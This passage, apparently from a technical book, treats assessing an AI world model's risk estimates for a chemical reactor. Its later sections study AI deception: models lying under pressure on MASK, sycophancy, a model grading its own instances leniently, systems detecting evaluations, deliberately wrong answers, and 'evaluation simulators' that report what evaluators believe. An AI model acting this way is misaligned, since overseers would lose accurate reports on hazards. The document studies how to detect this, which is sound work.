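For example, at ρ = 0.01, an answer of 0.1% is a failure if the posterior is 10%. A sequence of Predictors trained with increasing computing power is ρ-epistemically cautious if the share of queries in use that result in failures tends to zero. A single finished Predictor is (ρ, ε)-cautious if that share is at most ε.

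The proof of the guarantee is short because its convergence assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The assumption is that, as training continues, Q comes within a shrinking distance of P_n on a share of queries that tends to one. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between Q and P_n. Once the shrinking distance falls below ρ/2, failures can occur only on queries where Q is still further away than that distance, and the share of those queries tends to zero.

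The guarantee is asymptotic, so an assessor can't use it to determine how much training is enough. It also covers only most queries. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries, much as an established theory can fail when experiments reach a new regime. A vessel's safety may depend on such queries, and a controller that searches for actions with low stated risk may encounter the Predictor's mistakes unusually often.

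At ρ = 0.01, an answer of zero is acceptable even if the posterior is 900 in 100,000, so the assessor needs ρ to be no larger than her limit of 1 in 100,000. Even then, the Predictor could answer 0.6 in 100,000 when the posterior is 1.1 in 100,000. This would not count as a failure, but the assessor would approve the controller even though the posterior exceeds her limit.

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that exact posteriors are intractable and data are finite. They say their accuracy guarantees hold "with enough data and computation", and they recommend safety margins proportional to the approximation error, with abstention when uncertainty is large. If the assessor knows that Q is almost always within some distance d of P_n, she can require Q to be at least d below her limit. But d must be smaller than 1 in 100,000, or no answer could pass.

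The paper leaves measuring this computational error to future work. The assessor therefore has to find d by testing, but the usual tests measure averages.

### Rare harms disappear in an average

The most common measure of calibration is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with answers grouped by stated probability and each group weighted by its size. Suppose the controller puts 1,000,000 queries to the world model, each asking for the chance that a valve movement will cause a release of hot vapour. In 1,000 critical queries, the jacket is fouled and the feed is fast. The model gives a probability of 0.1% for each of these, but the true probability is 10%. If every other answer is exactly right, these errors raise the average gap by only 0.001 × 0.099, or about 0.0001. Yet the critical movements cause 100 releases, where the model predicted one.

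A small error in the other direction can remove even that trace. Suppose the model also gives 0.1% for the other 999,000 queries, where the true figure is 0.09%. The model then predicts 1,000 releases in total, and about 999 occur. Its calibration looks almost perfect, although its critical answers are still 100 times too low. This Predictor would also count as epistemically cautious with ρ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, even if the posterior gave the correct 10% for every critical query.

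The assessor learns far more by testing the critical queries separately. If she tests 50 of them, she has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one release, compared with 5% if the model were right. If she drew 50 queries at random from the full million, she would have a 95% chance of drawing no critical ones. She needs to identify the critical queries before she sees the outcomes, perhaps from the firm's hazard study. She also needs a small test vessel or old records, because nobody should try dangerous valve movements on a full reactor.

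If the new controller's faster feed raises the critical share from 0.1% to 1%, releases will rise from 100 to 1,000 per million queries, even though none of the model's answers change. A calibration score from the operators' years would not show this increase.

### False confidence without a motive

A model can state falsehoods confidently without any reason to mislead. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors by comparing generating a statement with classifying one as valid or erroneous.

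In the classification task, half the examples are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the theorem is

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − miscalibration.

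Miscalibration here means the difference between the share of training text and the share of model output above the threshold. The bound holds because both kinds of classifier mistake imply that the model generates errors. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text, a calibrated model must put about 10% of its output below the threshold. When errors greatly outnumber valid statements, most of that 10% consists of errors, because each statement below the threshold has too low a probability for the few valid ones to account for much of it.

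Birthdays are a clear case, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, with no pattern connecting names to dates. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The date a plant last replaced a particular valve is a similar kind of fact.

These bounds assume error-free training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with real data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything the source documents can contain. A model that faithfully repeated a false cleaning report would not be hallucinating under that definition.

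A Predictor can avoid the birthday error by giving each date a probability of 1 in 365, which accurately reflects its lack of information. The result applies more directly to a language model that drafts causal models or proposes explanations. If a draft says that a valve fails once in 400 demands, that statement doesn't show whether the model gave the figure a probability near 1 or chose it from many plausible ones.

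Ordinary pretraining pushes a model towards a weak form of calibration. If scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss, training tends to make that change, so the miscalibration term should end up small. But that term measures calibration at only one threshold, and a model that gave every possible string the same probability would meet this standard without having learned anything.

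Training after pretraining can make a model less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Those results illustrate the effect, but GPT-4 is several generations old, and four-option questions don't test estimates of 1-in-100,000 hazards. The assessor should ask for a calibration plot for her own supplier's model, using questions from the certificate and showing separate results for conditions that the training data hardly cover.

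Scoring can also reward false confidence. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than abstaining and scores better whenever it is right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores highest will therefore tend to keep one that guesses.

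Selection that scores answers against a key can produce overconfidence without breaking consequence invariance, because the key doesn't reflect what an answer would cause in the world. That overconfidence would be an honest error. LawZero's design excludes it by separately requiring that only the posterior has zero loss. An assessor who checks only for signals about consequences could miss a scoring rule that makes every answer too confident.

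### What failure-free trials can show

The other way to check a stated risk is to run the system and count failures. If each batch overpressures with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n batches is 1 − (1 − p)^n, a formula Butler and Finelli use in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The chance of no failures is therefore (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean batches. The firm's figure of about 300,000 clean batches comes from this bound. A single overpressure during the run raises the number of batches needed to about 474,000.

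*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and the system then runs for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer should therefore give only even odds that the system will run that long again without failure, however long t₀ is. For the reactor, this formula gives very different figures from the supplier's. The table shows overpressures per 100,000 batches, using the supplier's original two explanations and its 90% prior for a clear jacket.

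| Clean batches | 95% upper bound | Prediction for the next batch, no prior knowledge | Prediction for the next batch, supplier's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 15 | 5 | 0.66 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

After the 20,000 trial batches, the supplier's prediction is nearly eight times lower than the ignorant observer's, entirely because of what the supplier assumed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme case, in which someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours before testing starts. They accept strong prior beliefs if these have a scientific foundation. For the reactor certificate, that foundation has to come from chemistry, equipment records and the other evidence behind the world model.

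Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With one unit on test, the first failure would take more than a million years on average, and with 10,000 units it would still take 114 years. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

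Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. The reactor's controller seems to qualify, since 300,000 simulated batches at a tenth of a second each would take a little over eight hours. But the simulator gets the vessel's behaviour from the world model, so these runs, like a proof, can't reveal a blocked coolant line that the model leaves out. Tests of the model need real batches of resin, which can't be sped up.

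Retraining the supplier also weakens the test record. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that apparently only another long run without trouble can give confidence in the repair. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. They also knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one setting from its failures in another.

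A builder's good reputation adds less assurance than one might expect. If the builder's ten earlier suppliers all met their targets and the assessor began with no opinion of the builder's method, the estimated chance that the next one will succeed is 11 in 12. This also assumes that the new supplier is similar to the old ones.

On the line with relief valves, the firm can test the two steps to overpressure separately, which takes far fewer trials. If cooling fails in at most 1 batch in 250 and the valve fails on at most 1 demand in 400, the risk of overpressure is at most 1 in 100,000 per batch. Runs of 750 batches and 1,200 valve demands without a failure would support those bounds, each with 95% confidence.

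The saving depends on the model having the right structure. The valve's bound must hold when the cooling has failed. If overheated resin jams the valve in 1 in 20 cooling failures, the risk is 20 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini warn about this kind of calculation in software, where engineers often derive the reliability model from the design and so leave out faults the designers overlooked.

### Remedies and what they assume

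A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the actual probability. The logarithmic score and squared error are both proper. Replacing right-or-wrong grading, which is not proper, with one of them removes the reward for guessing, but errors about rare harms, such as the error in the reactor's overpressure rate, still hardly affect the loss. Under the logarithmic score, the model's answers to the 1,000 critical queries add less than 0.0004 nats to the average loss over the million queries.

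The builder can give the critical queries half the total weight, which raises the penalty to 0.18 nats. The weights may depend on the query but not on the outcome, because otherwise stating the true probability would no longer be the best strategy. Someone must also know which queries are critical, and the Predictor needs enough computing power to reach the score's optimum.

Recalibration corrects the model's answers after training. If 100 releases follow 1,000 critical queries that the model rated at 0.1%, the builder can add 4.7 to the log-odds of each such answer, which turns 0.1% into 10%. This works for similar future cases, but it can't distinguish between them. If half had a 20% risk and half had none, the correction would give them all 10%. It also fails if conditions change, for example if the builder fitted it to winter batches and the risk triples in summer. The limit on testing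 also restricts recalibration for the final harm, because 1,000 critical cases without an overpressure support only an upper bound of 0.3% on the risk.

Conformal prediction requires no assumptions about the model. The assessor sets aside n past batches not used in training and records how far each actual peak pressure exceeded the prediction. She adds one of the largest of these errors to the prediction for the next batch to get a ceiling. If the past batches and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering was equally likely, the new batch's error is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1. If she uses the largest past error, the chance that the new peak exceeds the ceiling is therefore at most 1/(n + 1).

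This guarantee would hold for the older vessel even though the supplier wrongly modelled its heavy-tailed pressures with a normal curve. But with 1,000 batches, the lowest chance of exceeding the ceiling that it can guarantee is about 1 in 1,000, and guaranteeing 1 in 100,000 requires 99,999 batches. The guarantee is also an average over all queries, so a ceiling that holds for 99.9% of them could fail on all of the critical 0.1%. She can calibrate the critical cases separately if she has enough of them, but batches run by the new controller may still not be exchangeable with those run by the operators.

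If the suppliers in an ensemble all share a prior and a dataset, they are approximating the same posterior, so any disagreement comes from errors in the approximation. When one estimates 0.4 in 100,000 and another 0.9 in 100,000, at least one is off from the posterior by 0.25 in 100,000 or more. Agreement is no evidence that the posterior is right, because five suppliers trained on a log without its failure sheets would probably all give the same low figure.

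Ensemble members with different builders, priors and data might catch more errors, but how much they add depends on whether they fail together. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three programs that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any vote. If the failures are independent, the system's chance of failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour. If they are not, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would require the same impractical amount of testing.

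Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written programs found a real improvement, but a much smaller one than if the programs had failed independently. This is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. The critical reactor queries, with a fouled jacket and a fast feed, are likely to be hard for every supplier.

With abstention, the supplier declines to answer when it isn't sure enough. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each test question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. The assessor's cap for a claim that a batch will stay within the pressure limit corresponds to t = 0.99999, where the penalty is 99,999 points. She can put the same questions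 to a supplier at several lower targets and check that the share of its answers that are correct exceeds each target. At the highest target, one rare mistake can outweigh all the correct answers, so she would again need hundreds of thousands of trials.

Abstention also depends on the stated confidence it is meant to check. A guardrail that withholds every action with a stated risk above 1% would let through all 1,000 critical valve movements, because the model's stated risk for each is 0.1%. A separate warning sign, such as disagreement within an ensemble or a lack of similar past batches, could help. If a rule based on such signs withheld 10,000 movements, including 900 of the critical ones, the expected number of releases from critical movements would fall from 100 to 10.

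As in the intensive-care unit, the benefit depends on a safe default. If the controller responds to an abstention by closing the feed and keeping the coolant running, the reaction should die down. If it leaves every valve where it is, an abstention during a fast feed could allow the overpressure the guardrail is meant to prevent.

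## Working out whether a wrong bound came from error or distortion

Suppose a reviewer later checks the line with relief valves, where the supplier put the cooling failure rate at 0.2% and the risk at 5 overpressures in a million batches. She inspects a random sample of batches and finds that cooling fails in about 1% of them. The real risk is therefore 25 in a million, over the limit of 10. She has to decide whether to repair the firm's records or stop trusting the supplier.

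She can't identify the cause from the wrong figure alone. An honest supplier that learned from a log missing four out of five failures would answer 0.2%, and so could a supplier whose training had favoured approvals. Suppose she initially thought a bad log was nine times as likely as a distorting supplier. If either cause would produce a low figure nearly every time, the odds are still about nine to one after she sees it. To change the odds substantially, she needs an observation much more likely under one cause than the other.

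### Twenty errors in the same direction

She might look for a pattern first. Suppose she checks twenty of the supplier's other failure rates and finds all of them too low, which helps controllers pass. If each error were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the rest, the chance of this would be (1/2)^20, or about 1 in a million. This method is called a sign test because it uses the direction of each error and ignores its size.

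The result rules out errors that are symmetric and independent, but honest errors may be neither. If operators at every plant log only one failure in five, each failure rate the supplier learns from those logs will be about a fifth of the true rate, and all twenty errors will almost certainly be permissive. A distorting supplier would produce the same twenty errors, so the odds stay at nine to one.

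The pattern may have other innocent explanations. If all twenty answers depend on one internal estimate of how fast deposits build up, they share a single error, which has a one-half chance of falling on the permissive side. Rare failures are also easy to underestimate, even from a complete log. If each record contains 0.1 failures on average, there is a 14% chance that all twenty records contain none, and a supplier that kept close to the recorded frequencies would then be too low in all twenty answers. The reviewer may also have created the pattern herself by choosing cases in which an accident had already happened.

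### Changing who gains

She learns more about motive if she keeps the evidence fixed and changes only which answer benefits the firm. For each of the twenty rates, she gives the supplier the same logs and drawings under two different rules. Under one rule, the firm may use its controller if the supplier's figure is low, and under the other, it receives money for a new vessel if the figure is high. She tells the supplier both times that a coin toss chose the rule. The toss carries no information about cooling, so the posterior failure rate for given valve settings is the same under both rules, and the supplier's answer should be too.

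Any sheets missing from the log are missing from both versions, so if all twenty figures are lower where a low figure wins approval, the 1-in-a-million calculation is evidence against a slanted log as well as chance. She should also test wording changes that affect nobody's interests, because a network can react to irrelevant phrases.

The coin toss matters because, without it, who gains can be evidence relevant to the bound. For example, a log deserves less trust if the person who compiled it wants approval, so even an honest supplier that knew this would raise its figure.

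AI developers already run tests of this kind. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade records of unacceptable behaviour by an AI. It sometimes told the model that the author was another instance of Claude, and sometimes that it was a different company's model. Mythos 5.1 graded the same record more leniently when told that Claude had written it, by about 0.1 points out of 10. The effect is small, but differences in the quality of the records can't explain it.

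Matching figures in the two versions are weaker evidence than a difference, because a supplier whose training had favoured low figures everywhere would give the same low figure in both. A supplier that recognised the exercise as a test might do the same. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

### Answers with and without pressure

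A related test compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when nothing is at stake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Many earlier tests marked only whether answers were correct, so a model could appear more honest simply because it knew more.

MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six types of pressure used, which include requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and instructions that privately supply the true facts but encourage a false story.

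After the model makes a statement under pressure, it is asked about the same fact three times with neutral prompts, plus two indirect prompts for yes-or-no questions to check that its answer is stable. These follow-up prompts are skipped if the original prompt supplies the facts. The model lies if its statement under pressure differs from its neutral answer, and it is inaccurate if its neutral answer differs from the truth. Evasive replies and unstable beliefs don't count as lies.

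Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. So an assessor could not have inferred from a supplier's accuracy that it would be honest under pressure.

GPT-4o's own reports give the method some support. When a follow-up question invited the model to drop its role and admit to a false answer, its reply matched the MASK label in 83.6% of the clear cases. The labels are imperfect because they depend on another language model's reading of the replies, which agreed with hand labels in 86.4% of 150 examples.

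Scores have since risen, though not steadily. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, gives the share of prompts without a lie as 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a lower share for Mythos 5.1 than for other Claude models since Mythos Preview. Instructions could get Mythos 5.1 to claim that aliens built the pyramids, even though its written reasoning described the claim as false and "low-harm". Anthropic has already replaced that model with Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new model's system card.

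*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's project, covers seven newer models. Most still followed the old pattern, in which honesty fell as compute rose, but two models, which the preview doesn't identify, were much more honest than that pattern predicted.

*Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, objects that the usual MASK score also improves when a model becomes more evasive or less consistent. In the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, and no model in the comparison was openly honest in more than 46%, so at least 27% of Claude's answers were neither lies nor openly honest.

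For the reactor, S is the failure rate the supplier gives when approval depends on the answer, and B is the rate it gives when asked a neutral engineering question. If S is 0.2% and B is 1%, missing records can't be the whole explanation, because the supplier has produced the right figure from the same records. If both are 0.2%, MASK would classify the supplier as inaccurate but honest. That classification would be wrong if training had also slanted the supplier's neutral answers, because B is itself one of those answers. MASK also excludes lies of omission, so it would not penalise a supplier for failing to mention blocked coolant lines.

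### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter whoever is asking. Suppose the supplier agrees when the plant's engineer suggests a failure rate of 0.2%, and also agrees when an inspector suggests 1%. The records were the same both times, so at least one answer is wrong.

Some of this movement could be legitimate, because an engineer's opinion is evidence. Suppose the supplier thinks 0.2% and 1% are equally likely, so its neutral estimate is 0.6%, and an opinion for either figure should double the odds of that figure. The estimate should then be 0.47% after the engineer suggests 0.2%, and 0.73% after the inspector suggests 1%. If the supplier instead repeats each person's figure back to them, it has moved much further than the evidence justifies.

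Whether the excess is an honest error or a deliberate distortion depends on how the supplier learned to agree. If people rated its answers in training and preferred agreement, training selected those answers for their effect on the raters. That fits the definition of distortion, although nobody selected the answers for getting dangerous controllers approved. If the supplier instead learned by imitating reports in which consultants agree with their clients, its error is honest even though the consultants had a motive, because its training never used the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call sycophancy a form of misalignment, and they attribute unwanted agency in general to both imitation and rewards based on evaluators' preferences. If a model is trained in both ways, its excess could be a mixture of error and distortion that neither label describes well.

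The reviewer can act without deciding whether the wrong bound came from error or distortion. Sycophantic errors depend on the opinion of the person asking, so a sceptical reviewer will tend to receive cautious figures and may never see the ones the plant's engineers get. She should have someone ask the same questions while expressing the opposite opinion. A good score on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, would not make this unnecessary, because a model's honesty under pressure and its sycophancy don't always change together. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than its earlier models but less honest under pressure.

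### Correcting the data or widening the class

The reviewer can also correct a suspected cause of the error and calculate how much the answer should change. Once she restores the 80 missing sheets, the failure rate an honest supplier reports should rise from 0.2% to 1%. If it does, the missing sheets explain the error, and she doesn't need to assume that the supplier distorted anything.

If the figure stays near 0.2%, it doesn't follow from the corrected data, so the fault lies in the gap between Q and P_n. More computing power should shrink an honest error there, so the reviewer should be more suspicious if the gap remains despite the extra computing power and is always in the permissive direction.

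The result of widening the hypothesis class is harder to interpret. Adding the blocked coolant line, with a prior of 1%, raised the original reactor's honest figure only from 0.66 to 0.67 in 100,000, so the reviewer needs to add evidence along with the hypothesis. Suppose she gives the supplier an accident report that is 1,000 times as likely if such lines block as it is under either of the other explanations. The posterior figure should then rise to about 2.7 in 100,000, and a supplier that stayed at 0.67 would need to explain why.

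A distorting supplier could accept a correction that a reviewer is obviously watching but keep its other figures low. The reviewer can make this harder by restoring the records of a few randomly chosen plants and mixing questions about them with routine ones.

### Inspecting internal representations

All these tests compare answers, but a network's internal activations might also show whether it represented the danger when it gave a low figure. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to tell blocked coolant lines from clear ones. If the probe indicates a blocked line but the supplier reports a clear one, ignorance is a poor explanation for that report.

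Lie detectors are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute over a certificate. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies from open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often beat the detectors. A reviewer trying to catch a new kind of distortion would face the same problem.

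Anthropic compared honesty and lie-detection methods in five settings, without using task-specific labels. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implied that the user meant to misuse the answer. This could matter for a certificate because a safety question such as "which valve settings would burst this vessel?" looks like sabotage, and a supplier built on such a model might give a false answer to prevent harm.

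Tools that work on a model's internals can also change its behaviour. Ren and colleagues shifted the internal representations of Llama-2-13B, an older open model, towards those it had under honest instructions, and its honesty score rose by 13.1 points. The model still lied in some cases, and making a model more honest doesn't by itself show what it believes about a coolant line.

Training a probe also requires examples where people know whether the line was blocked. The probe might therefore learn to detect what inspectors would conclude rather than the truth, since the two match in every example the inspectors got right.

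### The honest reporter and the evaluation simulator

This difficulty is central to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. The aim is to train a capable AI system to report what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe. Suppose the coolant gauge is stuck at a normal reading, but the supplier can infer a blockage from small changes in temperature. An honest reporter answers that the line is blocked. An evaluation simulator gives the answer the evaluators would believe, which is that the line is clear, because they rely on the gauge.

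If the gauge worked throughout training, both would have given the same answers and earned the same scores. Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalised this observation as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). They define an answer as honest if it is the most probable one under the system's own model of the world. They call a system robustly capable if it acts optimally for the training objective under every change of conditions they consider.

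They first show that every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator if evaluators make mistakes during training and the system can learn the pattern of those mistakes. This happens because reproducing the mistakes earns a higher score than answering honestly.

The second result covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Rewarding honest answers then favours exactly the same behaviour in training as rewarding agreement with the evaluators, although the two favour different behaviour later. If the training strategy doesn't favour some robustly capable systems over others, it may produce the simulator, so perfect feedback can't guarantee an honest reporter.

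The theorem shows that this may happen, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't apply to training that favours honest systems in some other way, such as by using their internal representations. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which excludes the case where nothing in the network corresponds to "blocked".

The evaluation simulator is a difficult case for the reviewer because it can pass most of the tests above. The table shows the results to expect in typical cases.

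| Cause of the low figure | Who gains changes | Pressure removed | Evaluators see corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted log, honest supplier | No change | No change | Figure rises |
| Supplier lowers figures that affect approval | Figure changes | Figure rises | Figure may stay low |
| Training lowered every figure | No change | No change | Figure stays too low |
| Evaluation simulator | No change | No change | Figure rises |

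The slanted log and the simulator give identical results. To tell them apart, the reviewer could block a line on a test vessel, leave the gauge showing normal flow, and give the supplier temperature readings that reveal the fault only when analyzed carefully. An honest reporter capable of that analysis would report the blockage, while a simulator would not. A weak but honest supplier would also miss it, so the reviewer must first confirm that the supplier can find similar faults when the gauge works or the evaluators know about them.

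### How far LawZero's design answers the problem

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems without goals, and name Scientist AI as an example. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both their paper and LawZero's 2026 safety paper. Even without having approval as a goal, a Predictor would have this fault if its probability for "the line is blocked" followed what people would record about the line.

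LawZero's main answer is contextualization, which separates facts from reports about them. A Predictor can give a high probability both to "the line is blocked" and to "the inspector reported a clear line", and a guardrail uses only the first probability. Consequence invariance also excludes rewards for pleasing evaluators. Bengio and colleagues say that these measures, together with data that has not been adversarially curated, are meant to remove tendencies to imitate people or seek their approval. This should help considerably against a supplier that confuses facts with reports.

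It leaves open which meaning of the factual statement the network has learned. The Predictor can be trained only on blockages that a person or instrument recorded as facts. If the records are correct, "the line is blocked" and "the plant would record a blockage" agree on all of those examples. If a stuck gauge sometimes produces false entries, the second reading fits the data better. The choice between the readings therefore has to come from the prior, as with the earlier pair of theories about harm and recorded harm.

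Bengio and colleagues write that a factual statement's wording can't determine its meaning alone, so the broader pattern of evidence must. This might work because a blocked line explains later temperatures, repair bills and ruined batches, whereas a theory of what people record has to describe both the physical plant and their recording habits. A prior that gives shorter explanations more weight would then tend to make the honest reading more probable.

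LawZero can also reply that its training isn't indifferent, since only the posterior has zero loss. The second theorem would then not apply, but only if training can detect departures from the posterior on questions nobody can check. The contextualization algorithm is unfinished and no tests have been published, so this is still a plan for avoiding the problem.

### Peer prediction and shared mistakes

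If nobody can check an answer directly, the reviewer might compare several suppliers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adapted a method called peer prediction for this purpose. A separate model, the expert, predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The second participant, the source, earns

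log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

The score is positive if the source's answer helped the expert and negative if it misled the expert. No one needs to know the correct answer, and the expert can be much weaker than the participants.

This gave peer prediction a large advantage in the experiments. A language model used as an ordinary judge did worse than random guessing when it faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded 100 times, and it resisted deception better as the gap widened. Qiu and colleagues also used peer-prediction scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This recovered most of the model's lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters.

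The first theorem states that if all participants and experts share a prior, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. The second assumes a large and varied pool instead of a shared prior. In both, honest reporting means giving one's own answer, whether or not it is true.

A shared mistake can therefore score better than the correct answer. Suppose four suppliers learned from the incomplete log and answer that the relief-valve line is safe. A fifth also has the valve counter's data and correctly answers that it is unsafe. Before seeing any answers, the expert gives each supplier an 80% chance of answering "safe". That probability rises to 95% after the expert sees another supplier answer "safe", and falls to 20% after an "unsafe". Each of the four then scores log(0.95/0.80), or 0.17, when its answer is used to predict another of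 the four. The fifth scores log(0.20/0.80), or −1.39, when its answer is used to predict any of the four.

The fifth supplier had good reason to answer honestly, since under the shared prior it would expect others to agree with it 80% of the time. It scored badly because the others all had the same gap in their data. The method can't detect a shared distortion either. If every supplier divided its real estimate by five, then once the expert had learned the pattern, each answer would predict the others as well as before.

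Peer prediction can help the reviewer find a supplier that misreports while others answer honestly. To find a mistake that all the suppliers share, she needs evidence that did not pass through the log, such as the valve counter. If one supplier disagrees with the rest, she should investigate why before discarding its answer because of a low score.

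## Deciding what the certificate may claim

Even if the supplier passes these tests and its remaining errors look like scatter, with some figures a little high and others a little low, those errors become harmful once someone uses the figures to choose between plans. A controller does this when it searches for valve and pump settings that the world model rates as safe. A designer does it too when they build many versions of a controller and submit the one with the best figure.

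### How a search turns scatter into bias

Suppose the controller compares 1,000 plans for feeding the vessel, and each has a true overpressure risk of 1 in 10,000 per batch, ten times the assessor's limit. Half of the supplier's estimates are too high and half too low. Their errors have a standard deviation of half a power of ten, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of three of the truth. A plan passes if its estimate is at least two standard deviations too low, which happens 2.3% of the time, so about 23 plans pass. The lowest estimate will typically be about 2.4 in a million, 42 times lower than the plan's true risk.

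The average of all 1,000 estimates is about 1.9 in 10,000, nearly twice the true risk, because an estimate that is ten times too high raises the average far more than one that is ten times too low reduces it. An assessor who compared this average with the plant's records would conclude that the supplier was overcautious, even though every plan that passes is over the limit. A single bad plan has a 2.3% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes rises to 21% with ten bad plans and 90% with a hundred.

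*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and with the controller's 1,000 plans it is 3.2.

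The effect weakens as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 correction raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07.

This is less reassuring for the reactor than it seems, because the firm wants resin and its controller looks for the most productive plan that passes, not the one with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 plans have a true risk of only 1 in a million. The lowest estimate would almost certainly belong to one of them. But about 98 safe plans and 20 dangerous ones would pass, and the controller would choose from the 20 because faster feeding is usually both more productive and more dangerous.

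Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to pull each estimate towards what one would expect of such options before seeing the estimate. An exact posterior already includes this adjustment. Averaged over worlds drawn from the prior, the plan with the lowest posterior risk is as safe as estimated. The curse therefore comes from the computation gap between Q and P_n, and from a prior that doesn't match the plant. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes the second point about Bayesian adjustment in general, that it removes the bias only if the assumed prior is the real one.

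Whether the assessor approves the best-looking plan depends on her choice of prior. If she expects true risks to vary around 1 in 10,000 by a factor of about three, the adjusted risk estimate is 15 in a million and she refuses the plan. If she expects them to vary by a factor of ten, the estimate is 5 in a million and she approves it.

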